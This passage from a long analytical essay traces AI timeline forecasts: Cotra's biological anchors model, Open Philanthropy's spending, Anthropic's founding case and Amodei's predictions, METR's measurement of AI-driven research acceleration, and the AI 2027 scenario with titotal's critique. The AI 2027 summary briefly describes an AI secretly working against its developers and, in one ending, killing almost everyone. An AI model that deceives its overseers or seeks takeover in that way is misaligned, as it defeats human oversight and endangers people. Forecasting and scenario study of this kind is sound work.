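AI research also seemed easier to automate, because programmers have written an enormous amount of code for models to learn from and much of the work gives quick feedback. She therefore put more weight on short horizons. She expected profits from early AI, and help from AI itself, to speed up progress further. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and scores on some tests had risen faster than forecasters expected. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in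 2020, though in her model that error equaled only about two years of growth.

Cotra was open about the social pressures on her estimate. A large change would make her earlier work look worse, but most of her friends expected AI soon, and she had often heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. She has since shortened her timelines again, giving about a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2032 of reaching a milestone well short of transformative AI.

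In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander blames most of the error on Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She based it mainly on a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because nobody could yet measure it and work on it directly. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, and algorithmic progress in the most advanced AI turned out to be about threefold a year.

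A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations. Suppose that training transformative AI would take 10³⁵, and that training compute keeps growing at a constant rate.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective computation | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 3.6 times | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve at the AlexNet rate | 4.7 times | 2038 |
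| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 8.3 times | 2033 |
| Computation also grows at the measured rate | 10.7 times | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was later because she expected growth in spending to slow. Her downward adjustment of the AlexNet rate accounts for about four of the ten years between the first and last rows. Most of the rest comes from choosing an easy problem to measure.

A more careful recalculation by John Crox, using a 2023 version of the model that lets AI speed up research, gives 2030. But that date still relies on the biological anchors, which can't be checked until someone builds transformative AI. A reader of Astral Codex Ten also pointed out that Cotra's own reasons for shortening her timelines in 2022 didn't include simply raising her rate of algorithmic progress. If she was right to lower the bar for what counts as transformative AI, that may also help explain why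 her original date was late.

### Objections to the model

Yudkowsky thought the method was wrong. He argued that machines do things so differently from animals that the brain's computation is no guide to what AI needs, and that someone would probably find a new approach well before 2050. No such approach has replaced deep learning so far, and computation has driven progress much as Cotra assumed. Even so, his conclusion that 2050 was too late an estimate looks right.

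The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model can depend on one or two weak guesses, a criticism that has held up better. He mostly meant the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, but he also noticed that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, objected that the model used single values for such trends when it should have used ranges. That made the model overconfident and is probably one reason it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as 2030. In the foundation's own review, *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* questioned combining so many different approaches.

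People could also get very different dates from the same spreadsheet. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, remembered changing each input to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the method could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, the intuition must have come first. The participant said that working through the model had changed his intuitions. The exchange suggests that the model is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the date.

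Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms but thought they missed the point. The title of his reply, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, states his view. In Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he added that the many ways of running the analysis all pointed to transformative AI this century. That was enough to justify making AI a priority, but it is much less useful for choosing between a one-year project and a seven-year one.

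Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, denies that events have refuted Cotra's 2050 median. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times faster, by 20% to 30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Barnett's own median for that is about 2045. Most people who call Cotra's forecast too late have a less demanding definition in mind.

### Whether the foundation was too slow

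In the same post, Yudkowsky (2025) accused the foundation of basing its funding on bad estimates. He believed the foundation had put its median AI timeline at more than 30 years and the chance of AI ruining humanity below 10%, and had promoted those views over sounder ones. He compared the foundation to an expensively dressed passenger on a sinking ship who, as others start heading for the lifeboats, announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink within a week.

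*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* was roughly right about the foundation's median timeline. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky, the foundation's leader, gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060, and he has since confirmed that he held this view for several years up to 2021. In his reply to the post, he said he now put the chance at more than 50% by about 2031, and that his earlier timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

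Some people close to the foundation had shorter timelines before Cotra began her report. Toby Ord surveyed eight staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, and their median dates for AGI were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The philosopher William MacAskill remembers that close advisers to the foundation's staff expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

Most outsiders were further off than Cotra. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, predicted that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million. Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. Yudkowsky's record is hard to score because he mostly refused to name dates, but in 2017 he made a half-serious bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030. One participant suggested that Yudkowsky will have been closer than Cotra if AI capable of this arrives before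 about 2037.

The median forecast had less influence on grants than Yudkowsky supposed. Karnofsky had based AI's priority in 2016 on the chance that it would arrive early, and he says he spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left. Another participant thought most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios where AI arrived early and the risk was high, because many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. The OpenAI grant fits this account, but the fellowships fit it less well.

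This did not persuade Yudkowsky, who said that funders who think disaster is distant and unlikely, but pay for papers just in case, tend to get papers that do more harm than good. The foundation's treatment of MIRI gives his complaint some support. According to one commenter, the foundation considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million in 2016 and chose the lowest figure partly because of the signal a larger grant would send. That decision had more to do with the foundation's opinion of MIRI, and its reputation among academics, than with AI timelines.

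There is better evidence for the charge of slow spending. In *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, Berger, who ran the foundation's work on global health, said that the team responsible for AI and other long-term causes was "significantly underspending its budget" because it didn't know where to put the money. In 2022 Cotra wrote that her shorter timelines should in theory have moved money to AI from causes such as preventing pandemics. They didn't, because the foundation had already wanted to spend more on AI and lacked the staff to find and assess grants.

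Karnofsky doesn't regret the pace. He says the people with the shortest timelines wanted the foundation to maximise the dollars it spent, and to fund more alignment research and less policy work. He thinks following them would often have made things worse, even if AGI is now only a year away. He has a good case on policy, because the Georgetown centre already had four years of experience when governments began to take AI seriously in 2023. The dispute over the OpenAI grant is also a reason for caution, since money given to the wrong AI project can do harm.

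But Karnofsky had already identified staff as the foundation's scarcest resource in 2016, and the shortage was still holding back grants six years later. Hiring and training more grantmakers takes years, so it was the kind of slow investment his argument recommended. The foundation could have seen this without a better forecast, because more grantmakers would have helped whether AI arrived in 2030 or 2060.

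## Anthropic: staying at the frontier because time seems short

Dario Amodei, one of the three researchers who had helped persuade Karnofsky in 2016 that AI might come soon, went on to lead research at OpenAI. Around the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. They wanted to find out how to make powerful AI safe, and had decided that this required building some of the most powerful AI themselves.

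### The founding argument

Anthropic explained its reasons in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), two years after its founding, so its account may be tidier than the founders' thinking was at the time. The argument has four premises and concludes that a company that puts safety first should be among the leaders.

| Premise | Would it survive a longer timeline? |
|---|---|
| 1. AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within a decade | No |
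| 2. Nobody knows how to make such AI reliably safe, and researchers need the most capable models to find out | Only in part |
| 3. Other companies will build these models anyway | Yes, but it gets weaker |
| 4. A careful company can stay near the front without speeding up the race much or losing its priorities | Yes, but it gets harder to believe |

The evidence for an early date came from scaling laws. In 2019 several of the future founders had shown that language models improve predictably as developers give them more data and computing power. According to a footnote in *Core views*, the jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had come mostly from about 250 times more computation, and the company expected the largest training runs to grow another thousandfold over the next five years. To many of its staff, that felt like enough to reach human level at most tasks. Even so, *Core views* claimed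 only a "greater than 10% likelihood" of broadly human-level AI within ten years. In 2016 Karnofsky had given the same probability, but within twenty years.

A thousandfold increase in five years means about fourfold each year. The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly twenty times as much computation as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so that part of the forecast was about right for its first two years.

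Anthropic gave several reasons for needing the most capable models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as having a model criticise and correct its own answers, work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models. And researchers who study a model's internal workings or change its training need the model itself, so renting access to another company's model isn't enough.

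This argument is much stronger if AGI is near. Computing power gets cheaper, so a university can eventually afford to train a model that only a rich company could have trained a few years earlier. If AGI were thirty years away, safety researchers could work a few years behind the leaders and lose little. If it is five years away, they might find a problem only after someone has built a system that has it. The need for frontier models also varies by type of research. Anthropic says its early successes in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, came on small language models.

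*Core views* says that the company might prefer the transition to take centuries, but has to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". It never quite says that others will build powerful AI anyway, but Anthropic has been plainer since. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, the company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the period ahead "both turbulent and inevitable". The belief that powerful AI is coming regardless, like Altman's case for founding OpenAI, doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. But if AGI were decades away, governments would have much longer to agree on limits, and "inevitable" would be harder to defend.

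Anthropic described the tension between doing research at the frontier and speeding up dangerous technology as a "balancing act", but said little about why it would succeed at it. The software designer Andy Matuschak found the document unpersuasive because it did not discuss the enormous incentives that founders, employees and investors would have to go faster, or explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. DeepMind's founders had already seen an owner's commercial interests weaken safeguards over ten years.

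The timeline also wasn't the only reason for leaving OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that the group distrusted Sam Altman and that Dario Amodei wanted more control over how AI was developed. They left quickly more because of cost than because of when AGI might arrive. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that scaling laws meant the price of training a leading model would keep rising, so the group was "on a clock". If they had expected AGI in 2050, they might well have left anyway, but starting a research institute would have made more sense than starting a competitor to OpenAI.

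### Amodei's forecasts

Amodei's forecasts soon became much bolder than the company's 10%. In October 2024 he described "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, forming what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

| Made | Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
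|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | None | Too loose to score |
| January 2025 | AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" is "most likely" in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Not met, one year left |
| February 2025 | A country of geniuses possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030" | End of 2030 | Undecided |
| March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
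| March 2025 | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months | March 2026 | Missed |
| June 2026 | A country of geniuses is likely if scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer" | Mid-2028 | Undecided |

In Amodei's January 2025 forecast, "most likely" could mean a chance above 50%, or only that no other two-year period was more probable. On the second reading he might have given that period a 30% chance, so if 2027 ends without such an AI, that would be only weak evidence against his judgment. The February forecast is a better test because "almost certainly" must mean something like 95%. If 2030 passes without a country of geniuses, he will have been badly overconfident.

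Amodei's dates have slipped a little. The middle of the range he gave in January 2025 was the start of 2027. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that scaling laws needed to hold for another year or two, which puts the middle at about the end of 2027. That is nearly a year's delay in seventeen months, though the later statement is conditional and he may not have meant it as a precise forecast. The later statement also shows that he did not think powerful AI had arrived by then. AI has since done better than most specialists in parts of mathematics, but "almost all things" includes much more than mathematics.

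The forecasts about code are the only ones whose deadlines have passed. Amodei made them at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. That October he said the 90% forecast was "absolutely true now" at Anthropic and some of the companies it works with. Anthropic's later figures make that doubtful. In June 2026 it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged into the company's software, according to Fortune (2026). If the share was only a little over 80% then, it was probably below 90% the previous September. The share may have been higher on some teams, or if he was counting throwaway scripts. In any case, his forecast was about "the code", not just Anthropic's, and few companies use Claude as heavily as Anthropic does.

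He was still much closer than anyone who expected little change. Scientific American reports that the share at Anthropic was in the low single digits before the company released its programming tool, Claude Code, in early 2025. It rose to over 80% in about fifteen months.

Even when AI writes most of the code, it may not be doing most of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI, but said of systems that design their own successors, "We are not there yet." Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate what this meant for research, and the discussion of his estimate shows why that is hard. One participant's team could test far more product ideas than before but found good ones about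 as often. Another participant pointed out that if half of a researcher's time went on other work that couldn't be skipped or sped up, even instant coding would only double the useful code. So an eightfold rise means either that AI is speeding up the other work too, or that a lot of the extra code is worth less.

### METR's assessment of acceleration

*Core views* had also predicted that AI would help with AI research and make progress "especially swift". In 2026 METR checked whether this was happening at Anthropic. It assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Claude.

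METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measure, an index that combines many tests into one score, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When every developer's models were included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, in which case the speed-up would not be exaggerated.

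METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

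Ajeya Cotra, who built Open Philanthropy's forecasting model, now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. A model's ability depends on how much computation goes into training it and how efficiently its algorithms use that computation. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally and that computing power grows no faster than before. The pace of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also run out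 sooner when researchers find them faster, so she settled on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3. On the same assumptions, and before allowing for ideas running out, researchers would then work only two to three times faster.

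Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Amodei's January 2025 forecast would then come true on time. But the index measures tasks with clear answers, and nobody has shown that progress on messier work has doubled. The result still surprised well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

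Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's public statements had also been more reassuring than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference mattered because a doubling is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),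 METR agreed that the models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The charge that the founders sped up AI

Critics within the AI safety community say that Anthropic's founders did much of the damage before they left OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei and others published a way to train AI on people's preferences, which OpenAI later used to turn its language models into ChatGPT. In January 2020 several of the future founders published the scaling laws, which showed every competitor that bigger models would be better. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a project using a few dozen chips counted as large. Some colleagues suggested growing more gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and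 then hold the model back, using its lead to make the model safe.

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, so the plan to hold it back failed almost at once. DeepMind put more resources into language models. Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT. Chinese companies also waited for ChatGPT before spending heavily. If nobody else was ready to pay for models this large in 2020, the argument that others would build them anyway was weak, at least for the next few years. One critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

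Critics say the pattern continued after 2021. *Core views* said that Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A month later, TechCrunch reported that the company was telling investors it would spend $1 billion on a model ten times more capable than the best one available at the time. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many standard tests, and that October it became the first major developer to offer a model that could operate a computer's screen and keyboard. Some early supporters say Anthropic's leaders gave them the impression that it would stay just behind the frontier. *Core views* does not promise this and says only that Anthropic aims to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new abilities.

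The best evidence that Anthropic showed restraint is from 2022. The company had trained the first Claude by that spring, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. A company that cared only about winning would probably have launched it. OpenAI set off the AI boom with ChatGPT that November anyway, so holding Claude back delayed the boom by a few months at most.

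Some defenders also doubt that slower progress would have been better. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human preferences, thinks the compute overhang was real. He guesses that using the available hardware early did more good than all the extra safety researchers would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. Altman made the same argument in 2023, but competition for chips also leads companies to build more of them.

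The claim about influencing rules is easier to examine. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying its safety measures to what its models can do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. Amodei says the company helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety practices. In June 2026 he called for a regulator, modelled on the one for American aviation, that could block the release of unsafe models.

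Anthropic's record on a stronger California bill, SB 1047, is worse. In 2024 it opposed the original text, which would have let the state sue developers over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted the state to act mainly after a catastrophe. Once lawmakers had weakened the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic had argued that the science was too young for detailed rules. This worry was reasonable but odd for a company that thought powerful AI might be two or three years away, because a law often takes that long to pass and take effect.

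By 2026 Anthropic was asking the whole industry to slow down. It urged a pause in June, and on 12 September Amodei called for an immediate slowdown and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). Less than two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's findings. Calling for a slowdown while accelerating isn't strictly inconsistent. If others will build powerful AI anyway, a company that stops alone only loses its place, while an agreement that binds everyone could work. Anthropic had also promised in *Core views* to sound the alarm if safety looked very hard to achieve. But it is now one of the companies that make the others feel they can't stop.

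### What evidence would separate the two sides

An invented example shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that 2,000 people outside Anthropic work on AI safety, and that the company has brought AGI forward by three months. Those people have together lost 500 years of work. Suppose also that Anthropic employs 200 safety researchers for eight years, or 1,600 years of work, but that three-quarters of this work would have happened elsewhere. Anthropic has then added only 400 years, so it has done more harm than good. But if access to frontier models makes the other 1,200 years of work 20% more productive, that adds the equivalent of 240 years, and the total gain of 640 exceeds the loss. This calculation leaves out Anthropic's influence on laws and everything else that people could have done with three more months.

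The number of months is the hardest part to estimate, and rivals' internal documents would help most. Musk's lawsuit made years of OpenAI's emails public, and similar records from Google, OpenAI and Meta could show whether they launched models sooner or bought more chips because of Claude. If Anthropic hardly appears in their plans, the charge against the company's conduct since 2021 is weak, although the charge about GPT-3 would still stand.

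Researchers could test the value of frontier access by repeating Anthropic's main safety experiments on weaker models that anyone can download. If most of the results are the same, Anthropic didn't need to be at the frontier to get them. It would also help to know which of Anthropic's methods other developers use, and whether those developers would have come up with the methods anyway. Lawmakers and their staff could say which provisions stayed in bills because Anthropic supported them and which were removed because it objected.

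The company could also provide evidence of its sincerity by giving something up. Both a sincere company that thought stopping alone was useless and an insincere one would train faster while asking everyone to slow down. Holding back a model clearly ahead of its rivals', at a real cost in revenue, would be much harder to explain as self-interest. It would be stronger evidence than the decision in 2022, when Anthropic had few customers to lose.

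## AI 2027 and planning for a few years

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about where using AI to speed up research could lead. It follows an invented American company month by month until the company builds superintelligence at the end of 2027. Five people outside the AI companies published it a year and a half before METR measured how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Nearly a million people visited the website within weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

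Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, a research institute. Thomas Larsen had done research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

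### From coding agents to superintelligence

In the story, the company OpenBrain sells impressive but unreliable AI agents in 2025. It cares more about using them for its own research than about selling them, and by early 2026 they make its algorithms improve 50% faster. That summer China's government combines the country's AI projects, and in early 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain gets a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This AI does the programming in AI research about 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. But the company's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still need computing power and people still have to choose which ones to run. By September OpenBrain has an AI that is also better than people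 at choosing experiments.

That autumn, staff find evidence that this AI is working against them. In one ending, the company keeps using it and has superintelligence by the end of the year, and AI kills almost everyone by 2030. In the other, the company goes back to a design whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a few people hold enormous power.

AI 2027 took its date for the superhuman coder from a forecasting model, and most of the early criticism targeted that model. Later critics have more often doubted the last step, from an AI that can do AI research to one that can do everything.

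### Why the title says 2027

Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the group began its first draft of *AI 2027* in January 2024. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to that median at the time. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. For the group as a whole, 2027 was the most likely single year, not the median. The group added a note to the website in November 2025 to clarify this.

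Lifland defends the detail as a trade-off. It makes the story less likely to come true, but it gives people something specific to check.

People also took the story seriously because of Kokotajlo's August 2021 essay, "What 2026 looks like". Kokotajlo and colleagues say that it got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. More than a year before ChatGPT, it predicted that language models would write out their reasoning before answering, that developers would spend more computing power on each answer, that the US would limit exports of AI chips, and that training runs would cost $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the essay could almost pass for a slightly garbled history of the years since.

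Some of the essay's predictions were too slow. Kokotajlo expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a system from Meta was already beating most human players in 2022. He also expected AI-run propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political zones, which has not happened on anything like the scale he described. The praise comes from people who worked with him, and the essay contains too few probabilities to score properly. But very few people made predictions as specific in 2021.

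### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler of the two models used to forecast the superhuman coder relied on METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. At an 80% success rate, the horizon in early 2025 was about 15 minutes, and the forecasters assumed it was doubling every four and a half months. They gave roughly a 40% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, and about the same chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

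They also had to decide what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with Lifland, chose a month and a half of work, while Lifland chose ten years. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, the two assumptions about doubling give very different waits for a superhuman coder.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if the doubling time is constant | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
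|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's much stricter requirement adds more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the rest shrink at that rate, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

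The best-known critic of the model, a computational physicist who writes as titotal, pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the curve reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts. When a Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

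METR had only eleven data points, and titotal showed that another curve with the same number of adjustable parameters fitted them about equally well. That curve gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, while the forecasters' type gave an infinite one. The forecasters' model also multiplied progress by a speed-up from AI-assisted research. When applied to past years, its formula implied that AI had already sped up research since 2022 far more than Jurkovic himself believed.

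The forecasters preferred their second model, which started from the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. They had fitted a curve to past scores to estimate this date, but titotal found that the code never used the curve, only dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph that Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared as the group's prediction didn't match a typical run of either model.

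Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for the errors titotal had found, and admitted that the graph was misleading. They also dropped one of their arguments that each doubling would take less time than the last. They kept their main argument, which was that an AI able to do a 100-year project probably needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one, whereas going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks may need many. They still thought a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. Without the assumption that doublings get faster, they said, the chance would be much lower but still above 10%. In a longer reply, AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they disagreed with most of the criticisms.

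Readers disagreed about how much this mattered. One complained that the technical details looked like free parameters tuned to fit what the authors already believed, and Lifland conceded that he had probably done this to some extent unintentionally. Another thought the modelling was only a check that the story didn't contradict known trends. That is a reasonable use for a model, but most visitors wouldn't have inferred it from pages of graphs and simulations. Lifland said he might add a disclaimer, but hesitated because people outside his circle might then dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He admitted that this could be motivated reasoning.

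### Later, then earlier again

The group has published its changes of mind with unusual care. The table gives median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the figures up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
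|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Group's range: 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Same range |

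In the summer of 2025, Lifland moved his date later after correcting the model. Ryan Greenblatt, who had thought that AI might make a sudden leap that year, influenced Kokotajlo. There had been no leap, though Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024.

That December the group replaced its old model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

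Around then, Kokotajlo's forecast was later than at any other time since *AI 2027* came out. In March 2026, according to Forethought, he gave AGI a 27% chance by 2028 and a median of 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. He put the chance of AGI arriving during the current US presidential term at 28%, the next term at 35%, the one after at 13%, and later at 24%.

The forecast dates then started to shift back to earlier years. In *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland cited METR's newer measurements and the fast growth of coding agents. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one.

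In August the group added a forecasting method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that coding would be fully automated when it made them 20 times as fast. The gain above normal speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. He estimated five months per doubling, which puts full automation at about May 2028. Anthropic's staff had reported in April that AI made them four times as fast, and after a correction their surveys implied a doubling time of about three and a half months. Those figures give a date of January 2027. AI Futures Project thought the staff probably overestimated their gains, so most of the sixteen-month difference depends on how far to trust their reports.

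### How the story compares with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the measures AI 2027 had predicted for 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to 75%, and by August 2026 they put it between 70% and 90%. In the story, OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in a year. At 65% of that pace, it would do so between late 2027 and mid-2029.

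| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI-like company earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The same company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Coding agents in real use, but computer-using assistants not widely used, in 2025 | Largely correct |
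| Chinese government merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |

Other forecasters, surveyed about the same year, also guessed too high on the programming test. The group's least accurate forecast was of how much the public would care about AI, although the group suspects it chose a poor survey question to measure this.

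By early 2026, METR's coding horizon had grown almost exactly as fast as in a typical 2025 model run that reached a superhuman coder on the story's schedule, but only two-thirds as fast as in the graph that titotal had criticized. This doesn't settle the argument over shrinking doubling times, because the rival curves only separate after the first year or two.

The group graded its own work but published a spreadsheet so that others can check the grading. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, an outside comparison on a small website, concluded that problems with AI pursuing the wrong goals had arrived before the abilities that were supposed to cause them.

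### The revision of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's dates more than any other evidence that year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its past rate. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches that speedup five months later. Three months before the update, the group had counted AI's effect on research among the areas where events lagged furthest behind the story.

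All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which they define roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They admitted that they had published in a hurry and might have made mistakes.

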